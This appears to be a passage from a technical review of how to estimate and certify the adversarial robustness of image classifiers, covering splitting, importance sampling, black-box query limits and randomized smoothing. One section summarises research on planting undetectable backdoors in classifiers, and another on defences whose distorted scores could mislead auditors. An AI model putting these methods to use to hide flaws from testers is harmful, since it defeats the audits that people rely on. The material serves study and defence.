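The cap at half the radius is extremely small, but a search can find it by following the score, which rises steadily towards the plane. Each splitting level is another plane slightly closer to it. With the floor lowered far enough and ρ = 0.1, splitting would need about 194 rounds to reach the misclassified side. With Webb and colleagues' usual 10,000 particles and 1,000 moves, that would require about two billion queries. Last Particle, with two particles and 50 moves, would need about 45,000 queries if its particles explored well. An attack that follows the gradient would reach the misclassified side in a few steps.

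An isolated pocket is much harder to find. In 3,072 dimensions, a misclassified ball with a tenth of the radius fills 10⁻³⁰⁷² of the larger ball, and if the score doesn't rise as samples approach it, splitting can't use the score to guide them there. Proofs that black-box testing has limits also rely on pockets like this. The reliability of splitting therefore depends on which kind of region real networks have.

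The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) reports that early work placed adversarial examples in "pockets" of the data manifold, the part of the input space that real images occupy. Later work found that these regions were relatively large and locally continuous. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) moved images along a line given by the signs of the gradient and found continuous stretches of misclassification rather than the scattered points that isolated pockets would have produced.

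In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, added random noise to each image 100 times and recorded the labels. Moving an image completely out of the adversarial region required noise considerably stronger than the distortion that had made it adversarial. The regions around the original images were even more stable.

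This rules out isolated points, but it doesn't show that the regions are thick in every direction. The ImageNet network they tested had 146,523 input values, so noise as large as the original distortion moves an image only about 1/383 of that distance in any one direction. An adversarial region's thickness in that direction could be a hundredth of the distortion's size, and the noisy copies would still almost always stay inside.

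Two-dimensional slices show similar results. Ford and colleagues took slices that each passed through an original image, an error found by noise and an error found by PGD. Both errors often lay in one connected region with a nearly straight edge, though some slices were more complicated. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows sections through a single image in which the boundary looks flat, strongly curved or very far away, depending on the directions chosen. It usually looks very far away when the directions are random.

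The evidence therefore favours broad regions with fairly smooth edges, which splitting can often reach. But most of it comes from adversarial examples that an attack or random noise had already found. Both methods are much more likely to find a broad region than an isolated pocket, so these studies can't show how common isolated pockets are.

Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, found that convolutional networks with higher accuracy had smaller decision boundaries, which suggests fewer folds. They measured the boundary by sampling random points and running a single-step attack from each. A very small pocket would add almost nothing to that measurement, so the result doesn't settle whether such pockets exist.

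Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) looked for holes in decision regions in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*. They joined four images with the same predicted label into a closed loop and tried to fill the loop with a surface on which the label never changed. They succeeded for all 6,000 loops in six ImageNet classifiers, checking labels at sampled points with a resolution of about half a brightness step per pixel.

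That is good evidence that the tested regions aren't fragmented, but it is little evidence about whether they contain small pockets, because the surface that fills a loop can go around a pocket. A soap film on a wire ring can bulge around a pebble, and in thousands of dimensions there is far more room to go around. The method deliberately avoids pockets by moving any point on the surface that gets the wrong label back into the right region before continuing.

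## When splitting follows the score to the wrong place

Splitting finds failures far too rare for plain sampling because each round keeps the highest-scoring inputs and searches around them. This relies on higher-scoring inputs being nearer to failure. But a score can rise steadily towards a rare kind of failure and stay flat on the way to a more common one. The inputs then collect around the rare kind, and the estimate can be hundreds of times too low.

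### A two-region example

Take two independent standard normal inputs, x₁ and x₂. The system fails if x₁ exceeds 7, which has a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹², or if x₂ exceeds 6, which has a probability of 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. The second condition accounts for 99.9% of failures. Let the score be

s = x₁ − 7 if x₂ ≤ 6, and s = 1 if x₂ > 6.

This score identifies every failure correctly, but it depends only on x₁ until x₂ passes 6. (A network can come very close to this with one ReLU unit that stays off until x₂ reaches 5.9 and then has a steep slope.)

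We run splitting with 1,000 particles and keep the top tenth in each round. The table shows some rounds from a typical run. The last column gives the share of particles that would have x₂ above 6 if they followed the correct distribution for that level.

| Round | Threshold on x₁ | Running estimate | Correct share with x₂ > 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.1 | 0.000001% |
| 6 | 4.75 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% |
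| 9 | 6.00 | 10⁻⁹ | 50% |
| 11 | 6.71 | 10⁻¹¹ | 99% |
| 12 | 7.00 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 99.9% |

In a typical run, the actual share is zero throughout. The run ends with 1,000 real failures, all with x₁ above 7, and an estimate about 770 times too low.

This error arises because the algorithm moves its particles in small random steps and nothing in the score favours a larger x₂. If every particle were instead an independent draw from the correct distribution, half of them would have x₂ above 6 by round 9, and the estimate would stop falling near 10⁻⁹. With the moves that Tit and colleagues use, x₂ keeps its original normal distribution, so each move has at most about one chance in a billion of taking it past 6. A run with 100 moves per particle makes about 1.1 million moves, so at most one run in 900 finds the larger region. Even with Webb and colleagues' usual 10,000 particles and 1,000 moves,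 about nine runs in ten would miss it.

This is an extreme case of slow mixing. At the later levels, the two regions touch only in a corner where both inputs are large, and the particles almost never pass through it. If a system instead fails when a single input is either very high or very low, the particles soon split into two groups separated by a gap that small steps can't cross. The final estimate then depends on how many particles were on each side before the gap opened.

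Repeating the run doesn't reveal the error. Under ideal conditions, estimates from 1,000 particles vary by about a third around 1.3 × 10⁻¹², so 30 runs would agree well even though all of them would probably be wrong.

The Last Particle test fails in the same way. With a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and an error rate of 1%, it should almost always reject, because the true failure probability is ten times the critical one. With 20 particles, the test accepts if it has found no failure after 512 steps. Climbing to x₁ = 7 takes about 548 steps on average, so the test accepts about 94% of the time.

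### Right on average, wrong in almost every run

An estimator can have exactly the right average and still behave like this. *On a New Class of Score Functions to Estimate Tail Probabilities* (Bréhier and Lelièvre, 2018) considers splitting for random processes, where the algorithm can redraw the rest of a path exactly. The estimate is then unbiased for any valid score and any number of particles. The estimate in the two-region example is also unbiased if the user fixes the levels in advance, however few moves the particles make.

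The rare runs that find the larger region make up the difference by overestimating. If only one run in 900 finds it, those runs' estimates must average about 9 × 10⁻⁷, some 900 times the true value, to bring the overall average up to 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Suppose that when the running estimate is 10⁻³, one of the 1,000 particles gets past x₂ = 6 and stays there. That particle represents a probability of 10⁻⁶. It has the highest score, so its copies survive every cut and multiply about tenfold each round. Three rounds later, the run stops with an estimate of about 10⁻⁶.

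Someone who saw that result among hundreds of estimates near 10⁻¹² might discard it as a malfunction, even though it came from the only run that found the main cause of failure.

Cérou and colleagues trace much of the variance of splitting to a few "lucky" particles, which reach a level at a point where the final event is unusually likely to follow. If none of the runs contains such a particle, the estimates vary little and look precise. *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014) found an effect of this kind in a simulated system with three stable states, where the estimated logarithm of the probability seemed to settle on the wrong value as the number of particles grew.

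Even without a hidden region, the estimates can be too skewed for the usual error bars. In *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, Breitung (2017) ran splitting 500 times on a standard test problem. The estimates were far from normally distributed, but their logarithms were close to normal, so Breitung recommends calculating confidence intervals from the logarithms. That wouldn't help in the two-region example, because the logarithms would cluster around the wrong value.

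### Counterexamples from structural engineering

Subset simulation is the engineers' name for multilevel splitting. Breitung collected simple problems with two inputs on which it goes wrong. Engineers usually write the score with the opposite sign, so that failure begins when a function g falls to zero. In one of his problems, g is the smaller of two functions:

- g₁ = 0.85 − 0.1u₁ up to u₁ = 3.5, and 4 − u₁ beyond;
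- g₂ = 2.3 − u₂ up to u₂ = 2, and 0.5 − 0.1u₂ beyond.

The system fails if u₁ reaches 4, which has a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, or if u₂ reaches 5, which has a probability of only 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. But near the origin g₂ falls ten times as fast as g₁, so the samples move towards u₂ = 5. By the time g₁ becomes steep, few or no samples are left in the direction of u₁ = 4. A run that reaches only u₂ = 5 gives an estimate about 110 times too low. *Rare event estimation using stochastic spectral embedding* (2021) uses the same function as a test and confirms the true probability with 10⁸ plain samples.

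Breitung also argues that the estimate can change even if the failure region stays the same. In another problem, he replaces one linear term with an S-shaped curve that crosses zero at the same place, and reports that the estimate drops from 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. The formula he prints would not cause this drop, because its S-shaped term never exceeds 0.5, so near the origin it is the smaller of the two terms and leads the samples to the right region. Multiplying that term by 20 would usually produce the failure he describes. For classifiers, his argument implies that two networks that assign the same label to every input could get very different estimates.

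Missing a failure region doesn't always lower the estimate. In a problem with four equally likely failure regions, only nine of Breitung's 50 runs found all four, while 29 found three, 11 found two and one found one. He warns that this could lead to systematic underestimation, but it shouldn't here, because the four regions are mirror images and particles in any one of them pass each level at the same rate as particles in all four. Losing a region lowers the estimate only if its particles were more likely to reach failure than the ones that remain.

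Cérou and colleagues give a general condition for splitting to be efficient in random processes with little noise. The most likely place to reach each level must lie on a most likely path to the final event. Applied loosely to the two-region example, this condition fails while the threshold on x₁ is below 6, because the most likely point at each level has x₂ = 0 and x₁ at the threshold, while the most likely failure has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 6. The condition holds for thresholds above 6, but by then the particles have already gathered near x₂ = 0, away from the most likely failure.

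Breitung's main complaint is that nothing in the output tells the user when more samples are needed. More samples would fix each of his examples, but someone can always construct a harder problem. He concludes that engineers should use subset simulation only if a separate method can check the answer.

### Regions that importance sampling misses

Importance sampling doesn't move through levels, but its samples must be centred in the right places. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, place a sampling centre at every dominating point. For noise of equal size in every direction, the first dominating point is the most likely failure. The search then rules out everything beyond a flat surface that passes through this point at right angles to the line from the original input. The next dominating point is the most likely failure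 still left, and the search continues until no failures remain.

Even a small problem can have many dominating points. For one ten-feature input from telescope data, Bai and colleagues found 53 for a random forest and 217 for a neural network with two hidden layers.

The traditional argument for finding every failure region, which Glasserman and Wang made influential in 1997, is based on variance. Suppose a system fails if a standard normal input is above 3 or below −6, and the sampler is centred on 3. A sample below −6 would have a weight of at least six billion. By the usual variance formula, estimating the failure probability to within 10% would take about 600 million samples.

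But the chance of drawing such a sample is about 10⁻¹⁹, and failures below −6 make up less than a millionth of the total. In practice, about 340 samples are enough. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* uses an example of this form to argue that a sampler can safely ignore minor regions if the sample size is moderate.

The paper supports this with an MNIST network that has two layers of 20 units. After a week, the search had found 100 dominating points and was still unfinished. Yet estimates based on one to 41 centres hardly differed, and they matched plain sampling where it was feasible. With noise of standard deviation 0.2 per pixel, the region beyond the first dominating point held 78% of the failure probability. A sampler centred on that point alone still placed about 0.9% of its samples in the rest of the failure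 region, which was enough to account for the other 22%.

This is reassuring about that network, but not about failures that the sampler can't reach. The same paper includes a random walk that is equally likely to cross a barrier in either direction. Sampling towards one side missed half the failures and gave an estimate of 3.18 × 10⁻⁴, with a margin of error of 0.18 × 10⁻⁴. Sampling towards both gave 6.15 × 10⁻⁴, with a wider margin of 0.47 × 10⁻⁴.

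In the two-region example, a sampler centred on x₁ = 7 would do much worse. With 100,000 samples, it would give an estimate of 1.3 × 10⁻¹² with an apparent error below 1%, and only about one run in 10,000 would include a sample with x₂ above 6.

### Scores with steps

A score can also fail to guide the particles because it takes too few values. If a system returns only a label, splitting can't rank the correctly classified inputs, so it can do no better than plain sampling.

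Rounded scores cause a milder version of this problem. If a service rounds probabilities to two decimal places and one class has more than 99.5% of the probability, the service reports 1.00 for that class and 0.00 for all the others. An image with a wrong-class probability of 0.4% then gets the same scores as one with a wrong-class probability of 10⁻⁹. If all the initial samples get these scores, splitting has no score differences to use in choosing which samples to keep.

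Tied scores can also bias the probability estimate. Suppose 90% of N particles share the lowest score, so the probability of scoring higher is 0.1. An algorithm that removes the tied particles one at a time, multiplying its estimate by 1 − 1/N each time, gets about e⁻⁰·⁹, or 0.41. Adding particles doesn't correct this. *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables* (Walter, 2015) shows that the usual estimator is inconsistent when the score's distribution has jumps like this, and gives three unbiased corrections that work whether or not the user knows about the jumps.

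Another solution is to prevent ties. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) describes a version for random processes that redraws the next step until it lands strictly above the level. This takes more computation, and on a wide plateau redrawing could take as long as plain sampling. Both approaches correct the calculation, but neither provides a direction for moving the particles.

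### Defences that distort the scores

Some recent defences deliberately make a model's scores misleading while leaving its predicted label unchanged. They target attackers who query the model repeatedly and keep each change to the input that lowers the reported margin. Masked gradients, by contrast, hinder attacks that use gradients.

*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) divides the margin into blocks of fixed width and scrambles the order of values within each block. In the paper's illustration, each block is 8 wide, and a true margin of 5.2 is reported as 0.84, while a true margin of 4.4 is reported as 5.48. The image closer to misclassification therefore appears much further from it. The jumps are meant to avoid a weakness in an earlier defence, which used a smooth curve. Fu and colleagues reduced that defence's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5% by alternating between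 lowering and raising the reported margin.

In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) use the model's derivatives to choose which probabilities to return. They make the reported margin's direction of change conflict as much as possible with the real margin's, within a limit on the total distortion. The method adds no randomness, so an attacker can't average the distortion away. Javeri and colleagues show that it makes random-search attacks accept bad steps and reject good ones.

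Both papers study attacks, so applying their findings to estimators is an inference. Splitting also accepts or refuses moves by comparing scores, so the same distortion should misdirect it. In Fu and colleagues' illustration, an image on the verge of misclassification has a reported margin of about 2.4, but one with a true margin of 7.2 has a reported margin of only 0.24. Splitting would keep the second and discard the first. Its particles would gather at true margins just below 7.2, and unless one jumped straight to a failure, the running estimate would reach the floor and the algorithm would return zero. A defence that leaves a fragile model's labels unchanged could therefore lead an auditor to report that the model is safe.

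Plain sampling and PROVERO aren't affected, because they use only labels. A developer can turn the defence off before testing. An outside auditor who knows the block width can recover a coarse score from Fu and colleagues' defence, because the reported margin always stays in the same block as the true one. Rounding the reported margin down to a multiple of the width restores the correct order between blocks but gives every point within a block the same score.

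### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to run the algorithm from several independent starting populations. This helps if the missing region is large enough for some runs to find it early, as it may be in Breitung's problems. In the two-region example, the runs would need about a billion moves in total to find the larger region even once, roughly as many as the samples plain sampling would need. The user should also keep the outliers. A single high estimate deserves investigation because it comes with failures that anyone can check.

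Changing the score can help much more. Bréhier and Lelièvre suggest running the algorithm with different scores and checking whether the confidence intervals overlap. In the two-region example, using x₂ as the score would give an estimate near 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ and expose the error.

A classifier offers a natural set of alternatives, one for each wrong class. Instead of following whichever wrong class is strongest, each run follows a single class j and estimates p_j, the probability that j scores at least as high as the original class. The overall violation probability must then satisfy

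max p_j ≤ p ≤ Σ p_j.

For MNIST this takes nine runs. If one of the p_j is well above the original estimate, the original run probably missed a region. Agreement with the original estimate is weaker evidence that it missed nothing, since all nine scores come from the same network and could be flat in the same places.

An attack can supply a starting point that the score would not lead to. If it finds a failure at x₂ = 6, importance sampling around that point can estimate the probability of the failure region there. An estimate far above the one from splitting shows that splitting missed something. But one can't simply add the failure to the particles, because the algorithm would count it as if it had arisen by chance. The attack also has to be guided by something other than the score, or it would end up at x₁ = 7 too. An attack that looks for the closest failure may not find the most probable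 region.

None of these checks limits how much probability could still be missing. The exhaustive search used by Bai and colleagues can do this. When it finishes, every failure lies beyond at least one of the flat surfaces, so

p ≤ Σ Φ(−βᵢ),

where βᵢ is the distance to the i-th dominating point in standard deviations. In the two-region example, the bound is 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, almost exactly the true value. However, the search requires the network's weights, and each step solves an optimisation problem that becomes much harder as the network grows.

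Stopping the search early still gives a bound on the probability of any remaining failures, because the search finds the dominating points in order of distance. With two inputs, if the first point is 6 standard deviations away, any remaining failures are at least that far away, so their total probability is at most e⁻¹⁸, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. With 784 inputs, the bound is useless because random noise is typically about 28 standard deviations long, and nearly all of it lies beyond the first dominating point of the MNIST network, which is at most 4.3 standard deviations away.

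Without a completed search, an auditor can still use the clean-run bound of 3/N. This bound holds for any score, but it can't rule out a missed region with probability below 3/N.

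## What black-box queries can and cannot prove

No test that only queries a classifier can rule out adversarial examples near an image unless it assumes something about the classifier. Each estimator so far can miss adversarial examples for a different reason, such as too few samples, masked gradients or a misleading score. Even a test that avoided all of these failures would need such an assumption.

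### A ball that no test finds

Let x₀ be an image with d pixel values, and let classifier A be right everywhere in the ball of radius R around it. Classifier B agrees with A except in a smaller ball of radius r, where B is always wrong. Place the small ball at random inside the large one, so that its centre is equally likely to be anywhere within R − r of x₀. Then take any test that makes q queries:

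1. Run the test on A and list its queries.
2. Run it on B. The answers match A's until a query lands in the small ball, so up to that point the queries match too.
3. A query on the list lands in the small ball only if the ball's centre is within r of it. The probability of this is at most (r/(R − r))ᵈ, the volume of the small ball divided by the volume of the region of possible centres.
4. The chance that any of the q queries lands there is therefore at most q (r/(R − r))ᵈ.

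If r is a third of R and the image has 784 pixels, this is q × 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about q × 10⁻²³⁶. Even with 10²⁰⁰ queries, the probability of finding the small ball is at most 10⁻³⁶. A test that certifies A 95% of the time therefore certifies B practically as often, even though B typically has an adversarial example only about R/3 from the image.

Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help. Until a query hits the small ball, every answer is the one A would give, so the answers carry no information about where the ball is. Choosing queries at random doesn't help either, because the bound holds for every list of queries and therefore for the average over random lists.

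Scores and gradients are no more useful than labels, since B can match A's scores exactly outside the small ball. B's scores can also be continuous everywhere, because in a ReLU network, one extra unit fed by 1,568 others can produce a continuous dip in the margin that fits inside the small ball. The argument works for any classifier A that is right throughout the large ball.

With few inputs, a test can find a ball of this size. For five inputs and r = R/3, the bound is q/32, which stops being a restriction at 32 queries. But a smaller ball is still hard to find. If r = R/100, the chance per query falls to about 10⁻¹⁰, so no fixed number of queries is enough for every classifier.

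The proof shows that a worst-case guarantee requires some knowledge of the classifier besides its answers to queries. It doesn't show that real networks contain small balls like B's, and it doesn't affect estimates of the violation probability. B's small ball fills about 10⁻³⁷⁴ of the large one, so Baluta and colleagues' PROVERO would be right to report that B's violation probability is below one in a thousand.

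### A known Lipschitz constant

There is no limit on how steeply B's lead over the wrong class can fall. If the tester knows a limit L on how fast the lead can change anywhere, a single query at x₀ is enough to certify a radius. The theorem behind CLEVER gives that radius as g/L, where g is the lead at x₀. For the handwritten 3, the radius is 0.35 if L is 10.

Certifying a larger radius can still be infeasible. Suppose every query in a ball of radius 0.7 returns a margin of 3.5. Each query rules out errors within 0.35 of the queried point, and a volume comparison shows that covering the ball takes at least 2⁷⁸⁴ balls of radius 0.35. The number of queries needed is now finite, but it is again at least about 10²³⁶.

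*Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) makes the same distinction for models of sequential decisions. Finitely many samples can determine the value of every state if the Lipschitz constant is known. Otherwise, the value could oscillate between sampled states, so the samples provide no information about the states in between.

Estimating L from queries brings back the original problem. A function can be nearly constant except between two nearby points, and *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) notes that a single such pair can make L arbitrarily large. According to *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026), unless every point has been sampled, the data can support a lower confidence bound on L but not an upper one. Certification needs an upper confidence bound, and CLEVER's fitted endpoint does not provide one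 either.

Comparing scores can refute a claimed value of L, just as it can expose a bad CLEVER estimate. To confirm the claim, someone has to look inside the network or build it so that the claim must be true.

The simplest bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants. Ten layers with a constant of 3 each give a bound of 59,049, which makes the certified radius tiny. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by using orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, and other operations that never increase distances. The whole network then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so its scores at a single image give a robustness certificate for that image.

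They scaled this design to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, one model was right on 57.0% of images and certifiably right on 41.2% at an l2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14. Another, trained for a radius of 1, was right on 41.0% and certifiably right on 22.4%. An outside auditor who can only send queries would have to trust the reported constant.

Access to the weights can also give guarantees about probabilities. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla et al., 2025) divides the input space into the regions on which a ReLU network is linear and integrates the input distribution over each, so it cannot miss a region. However, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and the paper's experiments used small datasets such as Iris (150 flowers). In places, even simulations with many samples gave estimates outside the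 guaranteed bounds.

### Classifiers simple enough to certify

Black-box queries can be enough to estimate a classifier's robustness if we know what kind of classifier it is. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) studies a certifier that receives only labels and must estimate the share of inputs that are misclassified or have an adversarial example nearby.

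Suppose the certifier knows that the classifier divides a plane along a straight line. In the l1 norm, the perturbation ball is a diamond, and any line that cuts off part of a diamond cuts off at least one corner. The certifier can therefore determine whether an input has an adversarial example by querying five labels, one for the input and one for each corner. Estimating the share of vulnerable inputs to within ε then takes a number of queries proportional to 1/ε².

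For the l2 norm the ball is a disc, and no fixed number of queries is enough for certification, because a line can always cut off a sliver of the disc that contains none of the queried points. Ashtiani and colleagues make certification possible by allowing some tolerance. The certifier must accept inputs that are robust to radius 1 + γ, must reject those that aren't robust to radius 1, and may do either in between. It queries the corners of a regular polygon that fits between the two circles. With γ = 0.01, 23 corners are enough.

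The first method extends to more dimensions, but the number of queries it needs depends heavily on the norm. In 784 dimensions, an l1 ball has 1,568 corners, while an l∞ ball has 2⁷⁸⁴.

Tolerance doesn't help with every simple class. In another of their examples, each classifier assigns one label to a single point and the other label everywhere else. The hidden-ball argument applies here with that point in place of the ball. Either answer from the certifier could be wrong, because the point could be one it never queried, inside the smaller circle if it answered "robust" or outside the larger one if it answered "not robust".

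### How many queries an attack needs

An attacker without access to the network also has to find adversarial examples by querying it. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) studies how many queries this takes. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the correct labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training set. It can query the network for q labels, choosing each query after seeing the earlier answers. It must then choose a perturbation for every input without querying again.

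The query complexity is the smallest number of queries, q, that lets some attacker cause, with 99% probability, at least half as many errors as it could with full knowledge of the classifier. With q yes-or-no answers, the attacker can arrive at no more than 2^q different sets of perturbations. If each set works against at most a share ρ of the classifiers that training could have produced, then q must be at least log₂(0.99/ρ). Classifiers whose decision boundaries vary more from one training set to another are therefore harder to attack.

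Głuch and Urbanke apply this to two learning algorithms:

- A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training example. For data on two parallel line segments, the attacker needs at least on the order of m queries, where m is the number of training examples. (This result replaces "half as many errors" with another fraction, which depends on the distance between the segments.) If the classifier were a straight line, two binary searches would locate it, however large m was.
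- A quadratic network separates points on two concentric spheres in d dimensions. The attacker needs at least on the order of d queries if the errors form a single randomly placed cap. That the real network is at least as hard to attack is a conjecture. Głuch and Urbanke expect about d² queries to be enough, since roughly that many numbers describe the boundary.

They also prove a lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs, which grows with the classifier's accuracy. Let δ be the ordinary error rate and η the error rate under the best possible attack. Suppose that, for every point near the data, at most a fraction Cδ of the classifiers that training could produce misclassify it. Then the attacker needs at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)) queries.

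This is a weak guarantee in practice. In an earlier experiment on the 500-dimensional sphere data, a quadratic network had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, yet half the points had an adversarial example within a distance of about 0.18. If C is 1, the bound is 64 queries for such a network and about four at an ordinary error rate of 1%, with η still one half. The definition also excludes attackers who query around each image they want to alter, as many black-box attacks do.

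### Planted adversarial examples

The hidden ball affects only one image, and nobody needs to know where it is. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can give any classifier an adversarial example near every input without any efficient query-only test being able to detect the change. Only someone with a secret key can find these adversarial examples efficiently.

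Without the key, a tester can't efficiently find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, so in practice the altered model passes any black-box test that the original would pass. If the original is perfectly robust, the altered model will look perfectly robust too.

The hidden-ball bound needs no cryptography and holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power, as long as the number of queries is limited. The result of Goldwasser and colleagues covers efficient testers and relies on cryptography, so a tester who broke the cryptography might detect the change. For certain training methods, they prove a stronger version, in which even an efficient tester who has the weights and the training data can't detect the change.

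A bank might pay an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company could later sell applicants a service that changes a few details of their profiles to guarantee approval. The bank's accuracy and robustness tests would not reveal that this was possible.

One remedy they discuss is to verify that the developer trained the model correctly. Another is to add random noise to every input before classification, which can neutralise the planted examples without detecting them. This works only if the noise is large enough to counter the perturbations the developer planned, and a developer who knows the noise in advance can plan larger ones.

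### A certificate from random samples

Randomized smoothing also adds noise, and it gives a worst-case certificate from black-box samples. It avoids the hidden-ball limit by replacing the base classifier f with a vote over f's predictions on noisy copies of the image. Each copy has independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for this scheme. Suppose f gives the most common label with probability at least p_A and any other label with probability at most p_B. The smoothed prediction is then the same everywhere within the l2 radius

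R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ),

where Φ is again the normal distribution function. In practice one sets p_B = 1 − p_A, which gives R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A). The proof for two classes goes as follows:

1. Move the image by δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves by δ too.
2. Among all base classifiers that give the original label with probability p_A before the move, find the one that gives it least often afterwards. Its decision boundary is a flat plane at right angles to δ.
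3. For this worst case, the probability of the original label after the move is Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).
4. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

If σ is 0.5 and f gives the same label to 99% of noisy copies, the smoothed classifier's certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. The base classifier f may still have an adversarial example much closer than that. Too few noisy copies land in a small ball like the one in classifier B to change the majority label.

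Smoothing is another case where the Lipschitz constant is known. As Cohen and colleagues note, later work showed that Φ⁻¹ of the label's probability can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever f is. The averaging guarantees this constant, so the samples are needed only to estimate the label's probability at one image.

### How far 100,000 samples reach

The probability p_A is unknown, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 samples to guess the most common label, then 100,000 new samples to count how often f returns it. They calculate a lower confidence bound on p_A from this count, using the exact binomial distribution and an error rate α of 0.001. If the bound is above one half, they put it into the formula; otherwise the procedure abstains.

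Even if all n samples agree, the lower bound is only α^(1/n), by the same reasoning that gives 3/N for a run without failures. With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.999931 and Φ⁻¹ of it is 3.81, so the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ for any image, even if f returns the same label everywhere.

| Samples, all with the same label | Largest certified radius at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|
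| 100 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3σ |

Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million samples. Splitting needs far fewer queries to estimate small probabilities, but Cohen and colleagues decided against Webb and colleagues' method because it appeared to lack formal high-probability guarantees.

A larger σ makes it possible to certify larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers were certifiably correct on 49% of images at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. Their ordinary accuracies at the corresponding noise levels were 67%, 57% and 44%. These figures come from 500 test images, and each certificate took 110 seconds to compute.

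The certificate applies to an exact average, but a deployed system has to estimate this average from samples too. With 100 samples, the ImageNet system took 0.15 seconds per prediction and abstained on 12% of images. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can't change the prediction based on the exact average, but can make the sampled vote so close that the system abstains.

### Smoothing in high dimensions

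The guarantee is much weaker for l∞ perturbations, which are measured by the largest change to any pixel. A change of ε in every pixel has l2 length ε√d, so an l2 certificate of radius R covers an l∞ radius of only R/√d, as *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) explains. For an ImageNet photograph, an l2 radius of 1 covers changes of up to 0.0026 per pixel, about two thirds of one brightness step. The best case with σ = 1 and 100,000 samples covers only two and a half steps.

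Other kinds of noise don't solve the problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove that for a wide class of noise, the largest certifiable lp radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) when p is greater than 2. For l∞ that is again 1/√d. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, show that protecting every possible base classifier at a fixed l∞ radius requires the noise variance in almost every pixel to grow in proportion to d, until the noise swamps the image.

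Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise. If each pixel of a 56 × 56 image becomes a 4 × 4 block, averaging each block divides the noise's standard deviation by four, so σ can be four times as large. The l2 radius then also grows by a factor of four, which offsets the growth in √d and leaves the l∞ radius unchanged. The limit is more serious when the extra pixels carry detail that the classifier needs.

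Some descriptions overstate the problem for l2. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes an upper bound on the l2 radius and concludes that the radius diminishes as d grows. But the bound multiplies 5/√d by the typical length of the noise, which is about σ√d for Gaussian noise, so the limit stays near 5σ in any dimension.

These results also assume that the certifier uses little information about f. According to *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), the limits hold for methods that use only the probability of a correct label under noise. It mentions a method that collects more information and certifies larger radii, but takes 100 times as long. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) likewise argues that the limits come from how certificates are currently calculated, not from smoothing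 itself.

### Smoothing in 2025–26

Smoothing is still a leading certification method. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls it the state of the art because it scales to large networks and works with any architecture. The main complaint is how much computation it needs. *RRISE* (2026) calculates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 samples each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, and proposes a surrogate estimator for the radius.

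Two other papers try to reduce the computation that certification needs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast, by calculating how noise passes through a linear approximation of the model. That approximation needs the model's derivatives, so the method is not black-box. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes proxy certificates that take less computation. Their guarantees are marginal, meaning that they hold on average over inputs, not for each input.

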